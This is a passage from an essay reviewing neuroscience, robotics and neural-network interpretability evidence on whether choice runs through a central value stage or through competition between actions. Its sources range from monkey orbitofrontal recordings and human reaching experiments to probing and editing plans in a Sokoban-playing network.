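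The cells also adapt to the range of values on offer. A cell uses its full range of activity to cover values from 0 to 4 when the best offer in a session is worth 4, and values from 0 to 10 when the best offer is worth 10. Full adaptation seems to take at least ten to twenty trials. So a good's value is steady from one choice to the next, but the same activity can stand for different values on different days. This is a mild version of the shifting baseline that Spurrett expects from efficient coding.

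The signals also combine different kinds of benefit and cost. In various experiments, orbitofrontal cells responded to the amount of juice, how likely it was, how long the monkey had to wait and how hard it had to work. Male macaques will give up some juice to look at pictures of females' hindquarters, and orbitofrontal cells reflected the combined value of the juice and the picture. This looks much more like a common currency than the bacterium's single enzyme does, because it covers very different goods.

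Effort matters to the dispute because it depends on the movement. A brain could represent the value of juice in one place and have the motor system subtract the effort of reaching it, as in the invented example of the interleaved mouse. Cai and Padoa-Schioppa (2019), in *Neuronal evidence for good-based economic decisions under variable action costs*, argue from recordings that the brain instead includes effort in a value that doesn't depend on location. On this view, the brain treats the effort of getting a good as one of the good's properties, like its sweetness.

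Rats and mice seem to differ from monkeys. According to Padoa-Schioppa and Cai, separate groups of orbitofrontal cells in rodents represent the amount of food and the delay before it arrives, and the cells' responses depend on location. The rodent orbitofrontal cortex may not correspond closely to the monkey region of the same name, or the difference may come from the tasks.

### The gamble before the eye movement

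Chen and Stuphorn (2015), in *Sequential selection of economic good and action in medial frontal cortex*, investigated the order in which the brain chooses a good and a movement. Two monkeys chose between gambles for water by looking at one of two coloured squares. Each colour represented an amount of water, and the share of the square it covered showed the probability of receiving that amount. One square, for example, offered a 20% chance of nine units and an 80% chance of one unit. The squares' positions varied between trials, so the researchers could separate the choice of a gamble from the choice of where to look.

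They recorded from the supplementary eye field, which receives signals from the orbitofrontal cortex and sends them to areas that move the eyes. Of 516 cells, they focused on 128 that favoured a particular direction of gaze. Their activity began to predict the chosen gamble about 160 milliseconds before the eyes moved, but predicted the direction only about 60 milliseconds before. A second analysis, based on how much information the activity carried about the chosen and rejected options, found a gap of 66 milliseconds between the gamble and direction signals.

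The same cells also seemed to take part in a competition between movements. Each cell's activity rose with the value of the square in its favoured direction and fell with the value of the square in the other direction. When the only square was in the other direction, its value didn't affect the cell's activity.

Neither of the original rival accounts predicts this combination. Chen and Stuphorn propose that the competition between goods and the competition between movements start independently. When the competition between goods ends, the winning good's value signal gets stronger and decides the competition between movements. The influence is one-way, so movement plans can't affect which good wins.

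The evidence for the order is suggestive but not conclusive. The gap appears when Chen and Stuphorn line up the trials by the time the eyes moved. If they instead use the time the squares appeared, the signals for value and direction appear almost together. They reasonably prefer the first method because the monkeys moved as soon as they were ready, so the start of the eye movement is a better guide to when a decision ended. But a statistical method detects a strong signal sooner than a weak one, so part of the gap might reflect how clearly these cells represented gambles and directions.

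Chen and Stuphorn also left out a small number of trials in which the monkeys quickly chose a gamble they normally liked much less. They suggest that these choices came from something other than the normal comparison of values, such as a bias towards one side or a lapse of attention. If so, the monkeys' eyes could move without waiting for that comparison, although they then moved to the worse option.

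### When a signal tracks value for another reason

A cell's activity can rise and fall with value even if the animal doesn't use that activity as a value. A monkey that expects a good drink may become more alert, and its heart may beat faster. Its heart rate would then correlate with value, but that wouldn't show that the heart holds its preferences. Padoa-Schioppa and Cai acknowledge a similar problem in the medial part of the orbitofrontal cortex, where activity related to value is hard to separate from activity related to the body's automatic responses.

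Cells in the eye-movement areas raise a similar difficulty, because they respond more to anything conspicuous or important. A target that brings more juice is more important to a thirsty monkey, so these cells might be signalling where to pay attention rather than the target's value. Showing the monkey a snake would help to distinguish these possibilities, because a snake is very important but has little value as something to approach. A signal of importance should therefore be high for the snake, while a signal of the value of approaching it should be low. Cisek and Kalaska would not regard attention as a rival explanation, because they think it is an early form of selection among actions. They may be right, but their view makes it harder to tell when the cells carry a value and when they only reflect its effects.

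A cell may also represent an option's identity rather than its value. In one experiment that Padoa-Schioppa and Cai discuss, monkeys looked left or right according to a rule, and the activity of some orbitofrontal cells afterwards depended on which target the monkey had chosen. This seems to conflict with the claim that the region does not represent location. Padoa-Schioppa and Cai reply that the two targets differed only in location, so the cells may have been encoding which target it was. The reply is fair, but if any response to location can count as a response to identity, recordings can rarely refute the claim.

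Much of this research began from the economic assumption that a decision-maker compares all its options on a single scale. *Representations of Value in the Brain* explains that anyone who accepts this assumption should expect to find an abstract value signal somewhere in the nervous system. An animal might instead keep separate signals for each feature of its options that influence its behaviour in different ways. Each signal would still correlate with value, because better options have more of the good features.

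A stricter test is whether the cells combine features at the exchange rate that the animal's choices reveal. If a monkey treats one drop of apple juice as equal to three drops of grape, then a cell that signals the value of the chosen option should respond equally to the two. The orbitofrontal cells that Padoa-Schioppa and Assad recorded fit this prediction well. In an experiment on curiosity, however, monkeys valued both water and information, and orbitofrontal cells responded to each but did not systematically combine the two as a value signal should. The region might therefore carry a single value for some kinds of choice and only the separate components of value for others.

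Even a cell that passed every such test might only receive a copy of a value from elsewhere, so experimenters also have to interfere with the cells.

### Changing a value with an electric current

Padoa-Schioppa's group passed small currents through the orbitofrontal cortex of two macaques while the animals chose between juices. The group made use of the way the cells there adapt to the range of values on offer. A current excites the cells for both juices, but the effects don't cancel out if the juices have different value ranges.

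Suppose the apple juice in a session is worth between 0 and 4, and the grape juice between 0 and 10. If each group of cells fires between 0 and 20 impulses across its range, an extra impulse adds 0.2 to the value of apple but 0.5 to the value of grape. A current that adds two impulses to both groups therefore raises apple by 0.4 and grape by 1, so the monkey should choose grape more often than usual. If the ranges are swapped, it should choose apple more often.

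The monkeys' choices shifted in this way with a current of 50 microamps. Over 96 sessions, the size of the shift correlated moderately (about 0.34) with the difference between the two ranges. In 33 cases, the researchers ran two sessions in a row with the same juices and electrode position, changing only the ranges, and the shift tended to change with them. Confusion or distraction caused by the current cannot easily explain this, because there is no reason why either should favour the juice with the wider range. Stronger currents instead made the choices more erratic.

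The shift is good evidence that the animals use these signals as values. But it also fits affordance competition, if the altered values then biased a contest between movements. *Orbitofrontal cortex contributes to the comparison of values underlying economic choices* (2022) is more directly relevant to the dispute, because weak stimulation in that study disrupted the comparison without altering the values of the offers. This suggests that the orbitofrontal cortex helps to compare goods as well as value them. But the stimulation could instead have disrupted value signals on their way to a comparison elsewhere, so the result doesn't show that the whole decision happens in the orbitofrontal cortex.

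Padoa-Schioppa draws a much stronger conclusion. WashU Medicine, his university's medical school, quotes him as attributing every choice based on subjective preferences to this circuit, probably including whom to marry. It also describes values in the orbitofrontal cortex as a necessary part of making a choice. The stimulation experiments don't establish this. A false signal from the orbitofrontal cortex might mislead a monkey that could have chosen sensibly without any signal from it, just as a false reading from one thermometer can disrupt a heating system that would work well without that thermometer.

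### Choosing without the orbitofrontal cortex

To test whether a region is necessary, experimenters can silence it temporarily. Gardner, Conroy and colleagues had already found that silencing the lateral orbitofrontal cortex didn't affect rats' choices between goods. In *Medial orbitofrontal inactivation does not affect economic choice* (2018), they silenced the medial part during the same task, again without effect. The method did work, since the same inactivation disrupted the rats' behaviour in another task, in which each new reward required more work than the last.

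However, *Neural mechanisms of economic choices in mice* reports that silencing the orbitofrontal cortex disrupted mice's choices. Mice and rats are closely related, so a difference between primates and rodents can't explain the conflict. It might be due to differences in the animals' training, the details of the tasks or the extent of the inactivation.

Practice is one plausible explanation. An animal that has made the same kind of choice many times might have stored its preferences elsewhere, perhaps in a policy that links each offer directly to a response. It would then need the orbitofrontal cortex mainly to work out new or changed values. But practice can't be the full explanation, because the current changed the choices of monkeys that had already chosen between juices many times.

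Results from monkeys with permanent brain damage fit the same idea better. In a standard test, an experimenter lets a monkey eat as much as it wants of one food, then offers it a choice between that food and another. A healthy monkey tends to avoid the food it has just eaten. According to Padoa-Schioppa and Cai, monkeys with damage to the central orbitofrontal cortex avoid it much less, although they still become full normally and keep their basic preferences among foods. Damage to the amygdala, a structure involved in emotion, also affects these choices, but damage to the hippocampus or to several other frontal regions doesn't.

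Padoa-Schioppa and Cai take this as evidence that the central orbitofrontal cortex and the amygdala are the only regions necessary for computing subjective values. The surviving food preferences suggest a narrower conclusion. A monkey that still takes its favourite food has some state, wherever it is, that favours that food, but it has lost the ability to update that preference to match its body's needs. With a similar deficit, the hungry and thirsty mouse would still prefer food in general but fail to turn to water after a large meal.

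Evidence from people suggests a more general problem. Padoa-Schioppa and Cai describe a 2011 study in which Camille and colleagues asked people to choose between combinations of foods. Those with damage to the orbitofrontal cortex made intransitive choices significantly more often than similar people without the damage. Such choices also violate the generalized axiom of revealed preference (GARP). Padoa-Schioppa and Cai conclude that the damage disrupts the ability to compute or compare values.

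That conclusion goes too far, because noise, shifting values, or forgetting what they had wanted a moment earlier could each make the patients' choices inconsistent. The damage was usually large, so the study couldn't identify which part of the region mattered. It does show that people with a damaged orbitofrontal cortex choose less consistently, which is what we would expect if the region normally keeps values steady across choices.

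*Orbitofrontal cortex control of striatum leads economic decision-making* lists signals of subjective value in three other regions, the medial prefrontal cortex, the dorsomedial striatum (part of the basal ganglia) and the mediodorsal thalamus, and notes that interfering with any of them affects decisions. These findings don't rule out a central register, because a strictly serial system would also fail if an experimenter silenced any of its stages. To show that several regions value options independently, an experiment would have to find that different regions control different choices, or that one can take over when another fails.

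### Do hybrid accounts fit better?

Recordings and interventions agree best in monkeys choosing between juices. The monkeys' orbitofrontal cells encode the juices' values regardless of location, and changing the cells' activity shifts choices in the direction expected from those values. These results are hard to explain if all valuation happens in the motor system. The good-based model is harder to reconcile with the brain preparing movements before the animal knows which one it needs, and with rats choosing normally while much of their orbitofrontal cortex is silent.

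Recordings from movement areas are harder to interpret. *Vacillation, indecision and hesitation in moment-by-moment decoding of monkey motor cortex* warns that the premotor and motor cortex may or may not be involved in making decisions, even though their activity reflects the movement an animal currently has in mind. If the orbitofrontal cortex kept sending out updated preferences, the premotor cortex could prepare and abandon one reach after another without influencing the decision.

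Hybrid accounts include both a competition between goods and a competition between movements. In Chen and Stuphorn's version, the first controls the second. *Should I stay or should I go?* similarly proposes that the prefrontal cortex selects a goal, and that ways of reaching it then compete in the motor system. A mouse might choose water and still have to choose between two paths to the stream. In Cisek's later "distributed consensus" model, each competition influences the other, so an easy path to food could sway the mouse toward food while it was still comparing food with water.

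Some hybrid is very likely correct, because an animal doesn't always know which movement a choice will require. *Macaque dorsal premotor cortex exhibits decision-related activity only when specific stimulus–response associations* gives the example of a person who chooses a pair of boots on a shop's website before going to the shop to buy them. Competition between reaching left and reaching right could not settle that choice. As its title indicates, the study found decision-related activity in monkeys' premotor cortex only when the animals knew which response went with which stimulus. When they know this, the brain can compare goods and prepare movements together, which makes affordance competition more plausible.

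Hybrids also fit better partly because an account with two competitions and influence in both directions can accommodate almost any order of signals. The one-way version is easier to test. If it is right, silencing the cells that prepare a leftward reach should make the monkey slower or clumsier at taking the juice on its left, without changing which juice it chooses. If the choice changed, and the orbitofrontal signal for the chosen juice changed with it, the movement system would be helping to determine what the monkey wants. The experiment would have to keep the monkey from learning that leftward reaches had become difficult, because a good-based circuit could then give the juice on the left a lower value.

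For preferences, the most important difference between the hybrid models is whether the comparison of goods finishes before anything else begins. Chen and Stuphorn's model gives goods priority, but it lets the two competitions start together and so abandons the strict serial order. It still has a place where the values of different goods are brought together, which we would not expect if preferences were thoroughly interleaved, as Spurrett suggests. That place seems important for some choices and unnecessary for others, so it fits poorly with the idea of a register that the animal must consult before every action.

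Most of these experiments also gave the good-based model favourable conditions. The monkeys sat still, saw a small set of options and finished each choice with a single movement. Cisek and Kalaska point out that an animal in the wild keeps acting while its options change. An animal that can settle on a good before moving when an experimenter gives it time may decide in a different way when it is already running.

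## Experiments on choices that continue during movement

If deciding ends before moving begins, changing what a target is worth should not alter how someone's arm responds during a reach. The effort of a movement should not alter what people report seeing either, because perception comes first. Researchers have tested both predictions, usually by having people reach for targets while holding the handle of a robot that records the hand's path and can push against the hand.

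### Corrections too fast to be deliberate

When a cursor showing the position of someone's hand suddenly jumps to one side, the hand starts to correct for the jump after about 125 milliseconds. A voluntary response takes about 320 milliseconds. Carroll, McNamee and colleagues (2019), in *Rapid Visuomotor Responses Reflect Value-Based Decisions*, tested whether money affects the fast correction.

Twelve people reached towards a row of three boxes, whose colours showed whether a target there would pay £10 or 50p. Partway through some reaches, the cursor jumped 3 cm to the left or right. About a tenth of a second later, the target appeared with equal probability in the centre box or the outer box on the side of the jump. People therefore had reason to undo the jump if they hoped the target would appear in the centre box, and to leave it alone if they hoped for the outer one.

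On some trials the robot kept the hand on a straight line, and the researchers measured how hard it pushed sideways between 170 and 220 milliseconds after the jump. People pushed towards the centre more strongly when the centre box paid more. When the outer boxes paid more, the average push was away from the centre, in the direction of the jump. This reversal was statistically reliable in seven of the twelve people, though not quite in the group as a whole. The pushes in the two reward conditions began to differ 163 milliseconds after the jump, about half the time a voluntary response takes. People also hit 77% of the high-paying targets and 69% of the low-paying ones.

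In a second experiment, Carroll and colleagues paid nothing for hits but made some targets twice as likely as others, with much the same effect. They then varied reward and probability together. The model that best fitted the corrections was, apart from a scaling factor,

$$V = w\,\ln\frac{P_O}{P_C} + (1-w)\,\ln\frac{R_O}{R_C},$$

where $P_O$ and $P_C$ are the probabilities of the outer and centre targets, $R_O$ and $R_C$ are their rewards, and $w$ is the weight on probability. If $w$ is 0.5, a target that pays twice as much but appears half as often is worth the same as the other. The estimate was 0.68, which makes $V$ about −0.25 for such a target and so favours the more probable one. People's fast corrections were slightly cautious, or else people cared about hitting the target as well as about the money.

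The strength of the correction thus depends on the relative value of the options and helps to determine where the hand goes. This makes it a good candidate for a preference in Spurrett's sense, inside the system that controls the arm. But the start of the correction may not depend on value, since the effect of reward appeared about 35 milliseconds after corrections normally begin. In pilot experiments, reward also had a negligible effect when people could hit the target every time. And the rewards stayed the same for about a hundred reaches in a row, which gave people plenty of time to prepare.

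### Changing one's mind in mid-reach

Resulaj, Kiani and colleagues (2009), in *Changes of mind in decision-making*, studied slower revisions. Three people watched a cloud of drifting dots and moved a handle to a left or right target to report the direction of drift. The dots vanished as soon as the hand moved, but people still sometimes set off towards one target and then curved round to the other. Most of these changes corrected a mistake.

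These changes of mind are puzzling because nothing new had appeared on the screen. Resulaj and colleagues explain them by the delays between eye and hand, which total 300–400 milliseconds. The last dots a person sees before moving arrive too late to affect the first choice, but they can still affect a second one. Random fluctuations in the dots' movement supported this explanation. Early fluctuations tended to favour the initial choice, and late ones made little difference to it. But when people changed their minds, the late fluctuations tended to favour the final choice.

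In the researchers' model, evidence builds up until it reaches a threshold, and the hand starts to move. Evidence keeps building up, and the person changes course if the total reaches a second threshold on the other side before a deadline. Suppose the first threshold is 10 units in favour of left and the second is 3 units in favour of right. To change the choice, the late dots would have to supply 13 units in favour of right within a fraction of a second, which rarely happens unless the first choice was wrong. A model without the second threshold, in which people used all the late evidence, predicted too many changes.

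This is clear evidence that deciding can continue after movement starts, but it also fits well with a decision stage, because in the model the person reaches a decision, acts on it, and then reconsiders. The task was also about what people saw rather than what they wanted. Resulaj and colleagues say that their model would need additions to explain a change of mind caused by new values.

Late evidence can't explain every reversal. In *Changes-of-mind in the absence of new post-decision evidence*, the experimenters told people to respond only after the display had ended. They still changed their minds in 3% of trials, and in 72% of those trials the reversal came more than 450 milliseconds after the display ended. People also change their minds when an experimenter hasn't rushed them into guessing. In *Evidence accumulation in the pre-supplementary motor area and insula drives confidence*, patients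 had no time pressure and could still see the display as they moved. They changed course in about 10% of trials, and a model in which evidence kept accumulating after the first decision could predict when these changes happened.

The state of the movement can also affect the choice. *Motor Effort Alters Changes of Mind in Sensorimotor Decision Making* investigated whether people revise their choices less readily when doing so takes more effort. Priorelli and colleagues describe an economic task in which a disturbance knocked the hand off course. Whether people then switched to another option depended on the hand's position and speed, and they were less likely to switch if counteracting the disturbance would have taken more effort. *Changes of Mind After Movement Onset*, by Cos, Pezzulo and Cisek, calls this kind of choice a "motor-state dependent" process. *Embodied Choice* (Lepora and Pezzulo,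 2015) includes a similar influence in a model of perceptual decisions, where the movement so far feeds back into the choice.

### The effort of acting and the judgement of what is there

An arm moves more easily in some directions than in others, and Ignasi Cos and colleagues reported in 2011 that this influences which of two targets people reach for. In *Motor Cost Influences Perceptual Decisions*, people with a free choice picked a given target 52% of the time when it was easier to reach and 44% when it was harder. Cos, Duque and Cisek (2014) note that people judge the effort of a reach remarkably accurately before they make it.

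A serial model can accommodate an effect of effort on choice, because predicted effort could be one of the inputs to a central comparison. It is harder to explain why effort should affect a judgement about what is on a screen. In *Perceptual decisions are biased by the cost to act*, Hagura, Haggard and Diedrichsen (2017) asked ten people to report which way dots were drifting by moving their left hand for left and their right hand for right. A robot gradually increased the resistance on the left hand to 1.8 times that on the right. The analysis included only people who said they hadn't noticed the change.

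People who met the resistance during the motion task became less likely to report leftward motion. The point at which they were equally likely to answer left or right moved by 4.3 percentage points of coherence, the share of dots drifting together. The shift was nearly the same when people had met the resistance in a separate task that involved following arrows.

People might just have used the easier hand when they were unsure. To test this, Hagura and colleagues had 14 other people alternate between answering by hand and answering aloud. The resistance shifted their manual answers by 7.1 points and their spoken answers by 3.0, although speaking took no extra effort. In another experiment, people answered "yes" or "no" when asked whether they could detect motion in a named direction. They became more reluctant to report motion in the direction they associated with the harder movement, but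 no worse at detecting it.

The best-fitting model suggests that effort changed how much evidence people needed for each answer but not the sensory evidence itself, so the resistance probably biased their judgement without changing how the dots looked. People had also learned about the resistance on earlier trials, and a serial model can let the results of one action influence the next decision.

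The transfer from hand to voice favours a central decision process. If separate circuits decided for the hand and the voice without sharing information, resistance on the hand should not have affected speech. Hagura and colleagues conclude that either one process decides for different kinds of action, or local decision processes share information about effort.

### Reaches that start between two targets

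When people have to start reaching before they know which of two targets is the real one, they often reach toward a point between them. Many researchers took this as evidence that the brain prepares a movement to each target and averages the two.

Flanagan Lab's *Decision-making in action* describes an experiment that seemed to confirm that people average movement plans rather than target positions. The researchers placed an obstacle so that people had to bend their reach to the right-hand target further left, but it did not block a reach straight ahead. When both targets were possible, people veered left, whereas averaging the targets' positions would have sent them straight ahead.

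But veering left also gave them more room to avoid the obstacle. Haith, Huberdeau and Krakauer (2015), in *Hedging Your Bets*, had already argued that a reach between two targets could be the best movement while a person is still deciding, because it brings the hand closer to both.

Wong and Haith (2017), in *Motor planning flexibly optimizes performance under uncertainty about task goals*, varied movement speed to test whether people reach between two possible targets because they average two movement plans or because it helps them hit the correct target. A slow reach leaves time to turn towards the correct target, but a fast one may not. People trying to succeed should therefore aim between the targets only when it helps, whereas averaging gives no reason for speed to matter.

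| Initial speed | Success when heading between | Success when heading for one target | Share of reaches heading between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slower (0.2–0.3 m/s) | 74.5% | 48.3% | 75.6% |
| Faster (0.4–0.5 m/s) | 34.9% | 44.7% | 15.7% |

People mostly used whichever approach worked better, even when Wong and Haith gave them much less time to prepare. If averaging were automatic, having less time should have increased it.

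Fast reaches might still encourage people to pick a target before they start. Alhussein and Smith (2021), in *Motor planning under uncertainty*, therefore examined the plans behind reaches aimed between two targets. Sixteen people learned to counter a robot that pushed the hand one way during reaches to a left or right target and the opposite way during reaches to a centre target. The researchers then showed the left and right targets together and removed one after the hand had moved 3 cm.

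People who averaged the plans for left and right would push back in the direction that suited those two targets, while people with a single plan to go up the middle would push in the opposite direction, as they had learned to do for the centre target. On a scale from −1 for averaging to +1 for the single plan, people scored 0.77. Allowing for natural variation in the direction of their reaches raised the score to 1.0.

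Alhussein and Smith also made the obstacle narrow enough that people reaching only for the blocked target went round the outside. Averaging that movement with a reach to the other target would have steered the hand towards the obstacle. Instead, 26 people veered an average of 2.7° away from it.

Nashed, Diamond and colleagues (2017), in *Grip force when reaching with target uncertainty provides evidence for motor optimization*, used an object that people had to grip tightly when moving to either side but only lightly when moving straight ahead. People should grip it tightly on the way up the middle if they are averaging two sideways plans, and lightly if they are following a single plan. The group, which included researchers who had earlier argued for averaging, concluded in favour of a single plan.

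In-between reaches are therefore poor evidence that movement plans compete side by side, which fits the recordings that usually showed monkeys preparing one reach at a time. But people still started moving before they knew where their reach would end. A defender of the serial model could say that they finished deciding to aim between the targets before they moved, then made another decision when the correct target became clear. The experimenters also forced people to start early, so the overlap between deciding and moving may be poor evidence of what people do when they can wait.

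### Looking and liking

Looking at something is also an action, and it might affect how much a person likes what they see. In 2003, Shinsuke Shimojo and colleagues asked people which of two faces was more attractive. Shortly before answering, people looked more and more at the face they were about to choose. The researchers then controlled where people looked by showing the faces in turn on opposite sides of a screen, one for longer than the other. People chose the face they had looked at for longer somewhat more often, but this effect did not appear when they could see the faces without moving their eyes.

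Later experiments give mixed support to the idea that moving the eyes creates liking. In 2009, Hiroshi Nittono and Yuka Wada found no such effect with graphic patterns. Bird, Lauwereyns and Crawford reproduced the effect with faces in 2012, but also found it when the faces appeared in the centre and no eye movement was necessary. The effect may therefore come from seeing a face for longer. Mackenzie Glaholt and Eyal Reingold found that people's gaze also drifts towards their eventual answer in judgements unrelated to liking.

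Gaze and choice seem to influence each other, since gaze determines which option people see for longer. But a serial model can explain this with a loop. The eyes supply information to a central comparison, and the option currently ahead in that comparison attracts the next look.

### Could a central stage repeat itself or prepare responses?

A central stage that runs more than once would explain much of what these findings show. It could choose a target, start the hand moving, and choose again when more evidence arrives. This account fits the changes of mind that Resulaj and colleagues observed. It fits the fast corrections less well, because value affects them much sooner than people can respond voluntarily.

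The defender can say that the central stage prepared those corrections. Before the reach, it could compute that the outer boxes carry larger rewards and set the arm to go along with any jump towards them. Carroll and colleagues accept that higher brain areas might set the strength of such responses in advance. On this account, the arm's control system would use the central stage's valuation rather than make its own.

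An experimenter could test whether the response was fixed beforehand by changing the rewards after the hand starts moving. If the response was fixed, the fast correction should still follow the old rewards. If it followed the new ones, a defender of a separate decision stage could say that the person had prepared a response for each possible set of rewards. Using many colours whose values people had learned separately, in combinations they had never seen, would make that unlikely. Varying the time between the change in rewards and the cursor's jump would show how quickly new values take effect. An effect too fast for any plausible central comparison would be good evidence that valuation happens within movement control.

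Disrupting a candidate central region after the reach begins would provide another test. If the region only prepares the corrections, they should remain sensitive to the original rewards but fail to adjust to new ones. If it also makes the later decisions, there should be fewer changes of mind based on value.

A theory with a repeating decision stage also needs a limit on how often that stage can run. Without one, a central agent could recalculate at every moment and turn round in mid-run, just as the interleaved mouse did when its cost signals arrived late. If each decision takes a minimum time, revisions should come in separate steps at least that far apart. Corrections that changed smoothly with each new piece of information about value would be evidence against such a stage, provided the experimenter could show that the arm's slow response was not smoothing out the steps.

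## Robots, simulated animals and trained neural networks

Researchers studying people have to infer the order of processing from reaction times and curved reaching movements, but a machine's internal workings can be inspected directly. Some engineers have built robots and simulated animals without a central decision stage to see how well they would perform. Others have trained neural networks without specifying how they should choose, then examined how the networks make choices.

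### Layers that override one another

The subsumption architecture, which Rodney Brooks developed for mobile robots in the 1980s, is the best-known attempt to do without a central stage. LibreTexts' *Horizontal Layers of Control*, a textbook chapter, presents it as an alternative to the classical sandwich, which Brooks pictured as a row of layers between the sensors and the motors, with every signal passing through all of them. In his design, each layer runs from sensors to motors and controls one activity. In the textbook's example, the lowest layer drives the robot forward and the next one steers, so the robot wanders when both are running. If the lowest layer fails, the wheels still turn from side to side but the robot stays in place.

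A higher layer can override a lower one by blocking its signal or by replacing that signal with its own. Either effect soon wears off, and the lower layer takes over again. Suppose a robot mouse has a layer for wandering, one above it for approaching water, and one at the top for fleeing. When the water sensor responds, the approach layer replaces the wandering layer's steering signal. When the owl detector responds, the fleeing layer replaces the signals of both lower layers. The robot never lists its options. If someone disconnects the top layer, the other two keep working.

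One layer can override another without comparing the value of their actions. The signal from the fleeing layer is a command, such as "turn left", and carries no information about how much the robot would gain by turning. The designer made that comparison in advance and built the result into the wiring. The robot therefore can't make trade-offs, which is Spurrett's objection to fixed hierarchies in animals. A designer could add one trade-off by making dryness raise the threshold for fleeing. But each pair of layers would need its own adjustment, and a robot with twenty layers has 190 pairs. Putting all the signals on one scale would soon be less work, even though it would create the kind of bottleneck that Spurrett defends against Brooks.

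The textbook describes something like Brooks's layers in human vision. One patient with a brain injury couldn't describe the shape or orientation of any outline, yet could put objects through angled slots as accurately as anyone else. Evidently, vision can guide the hand without going through the processes that support description. But this route determined only how the patient carried out the action. The experimenter's request and the patient's willingness to comply had already determined which action to perform.

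### Simulated animals with competing needs

Brooks's early robots had few needs to balance. In his 1993 doctoral thesis, Toby Tyrrell gave a simulated animal many needs, including food, water, warmth, safety from predators and mating. He compared several schemes for selecting its actions in the same simulated world. In a strict hierarchy, the animal first settles which need to serve and then considers only actions that serve it. In a free-flow hierarchy, a design by the roboticists Julio Rosenblatt and David Payton, every need adds weight to each action that would serve it, and the animal chooses only at the last step. Tyrrell's modified version of the free-flow design did best.

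An invented example shows how a free-flow hierarchy can choose a more beneficial action than a strict one. A mouse can go left to food, right to water, or straight on to a place with a little of both. Hunger gives a score of 0.5 to going left and 0.4 to going straight on. Thirst gives 0.45 to going right and 0.35 to going straight on. A strict hierarchy uses only the scores from the strongest need, hunger, so the mouse goes left for a total benefit of 0.5. A free-flow hierarchy adds the scores from both needs for each action, so the mouse goes straight on for a total of 0.75.

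Free flow removes early decisions but still requires a final comparison. All the support converges on the actions, which serve as a final common path, and it must be on a common scale for the sums to be meaningful. Tyrrell also supplied the structure himself, so his comparison provides little evidence about whether learning or evolution would produce it. Adding up support makes sense only if the resulting compromise is useful, and a course between two targets isn't useful when nothing lies between them.

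Anil Seth went further in the late 1990s by evolving agents with no selection module. His simulated agents had two wheels and sensors for food, water and traps. Links ran directly from the sensors to the wheels, and the signals arriving at a wheel combined to set its speed. A genetic algorithm, which repeatedly copies the more successful agents with random changes, shaped the links and how they depended on the agent's reserves. The evolved agents collected food and water, avoided traps, and turned towards whatever they were short of. No part of them represented an action such as "go to the water" or selected one, although an observer would say that they chose between actions.

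If a link gets stronger as the agent's water runs low, its signal reflects how much the agent would gain by approaching water and helps determine how the agent moves. This comes close to a preference in Spurrett's sense, with no separate stage between sensor and wheel. However, the agents' bodies were easy to control. Any pair of wheel speeds is a possible movement, so their signals could safely blend, whereas a dog can't walk and scratch with the same leg at once. The agents also reacted only to what they sensed and to their own reserves. An agent like this could not enter an empty tunnel to reach a stream at the far end, because nothing at the entrance would attract it.

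### What looking inside a network can establish

A trained network can do much more than these agents, but nobody designed its inner workings. It is a long chain of simple calculations whose settings come from training. Researchers can read every intermediate number, called an activation, but have to work out what the activations do.

Researchers might first try to decode a value or a plan from the network, usually with a linear probe, which is a weighted sum of activations fitted to predict it. A successful probe shows that the information is present but, as with recordings from brains, not that the network uses it. To find out whether it does, researchers change the activations and see whether behaviour changes. To show that a value is the only route to behaviour, they would also have to remove it and find that sensible choices disappeared, with no other part of the network able to take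 over. Showing that an agent consults a central register before each action would require this last result.

Two early studies are now mainly of historical interest. In 2023, Ulisse Mini and colleagues examined a network that finds its way through mazes to a piece of cheese. They found a small group of activations that tracked the cheese's position, and could partly redirect the network by editing them. During training the cheese had always been near the top right corner, and the network sometimes headed there even when the cheese was elsewhere, so its behaviour didn't reflect a single goal. In 2024, Erik Jenner and colleagues found evidence that a strong chess network's choice of move depends on information about moves it might make later. They did not investigate whether the network forms and evaluates whole plans.

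### Reading a plan in Sokoban

Sokoban is a puzzle in which a player on a small grid pushes four boxes onto four targets. The player can't pull boxes, so pushing one into a corner can make the puzzle impossible to solve. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) trained a network to play Sokoban through trial, error and reward, without giving it a model of how moves change the board. The network has three layers and runs through them three times before each move. Each layer holds 32 numbers for every square of the board.

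Bush and colleagues guessed that a planning network might record, for each square, the direction from which the player would next step onto it and the direction in which the player would next push a box off it. For each, the possible values were up, down, left, right and never. A probe that received only a square's 32 numbers predicted these values far better than a probe that received the board. Including the eight surrounding squares hardly helped, so the network keeps the plan for each square at that square.

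The answers for all the squares, drawn as arrows, usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. Routes grew forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, several at a time. Sometimes a route ran into an obstacle and the network replaced it with a longer one. The researchers made the player stand still for its first five moves, which gave the network fifteen extra runs through its layers. Over those runs, the decoded plans became better predictions of the player's later actions.

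### Changing the plan

To test whether the network used these plans, the researchers added a probe's own weights to the activations at chosen squares:

$$g'_{x,y} = g_{x,y} + w_k.$$

Here $g_{x,y}$ stands for the 32 numbers at one square, and $w_k$ for the probe's weights for answer $k$. Adding the weights for "never" pushes the numbers towards those of a square the player won't use again.

The researchers made 200 levels in which the player could take a short or a long route, and another 200 in which a box could take either a short or a long route. The network normally takes the short route. They added "never" along the short route and an arrow at the start of the long one, and counted an edit as successful only if the network then solved the puzzle using the long route. For comparison, they made edits of similar size with random weights.

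| Layer edited | Player takes long route | Same, random weights | Box takes long route | Same, random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Editing any one layer was often enough to change the player's whole route. Random weights also worked surprisingly often, probably because almost any disturbance on the short route can make the network avoid that route. The difference between the columns is therefore better evidence than the success rates alone.

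Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, examined another network of the same design and read its plans without probes. Each of the 32 numbers, taken across the whole board, forms a channel, and many channels have a simple meaning. In a "box right" channel, high activation at a square means a box there will go right. Of the network's 96 channels, 59 hold parts of the plan.

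Directly editing these channels changed the player's next move as intended 88% of the time. Edits based on earlier probes succeeded 83% of the time for plans about boxes and only 21% for plans about the player's own movement. Taufeeque and colleagues explain that the probes also gave weight to channels that merely correlated with the plan.

They also erased what the plan channels had retained from the previous move, so that the network had to recompute it from the current board. The network then solved 58% fewer puzzles. It solved 11% fewer when they erased the other 37 channels instead, and 41% fewer when they erased 37 randomly chosen plan channels. The network relies heavily on its stored plans, but it could still solve many puzzles without them.

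### How the network picks a route

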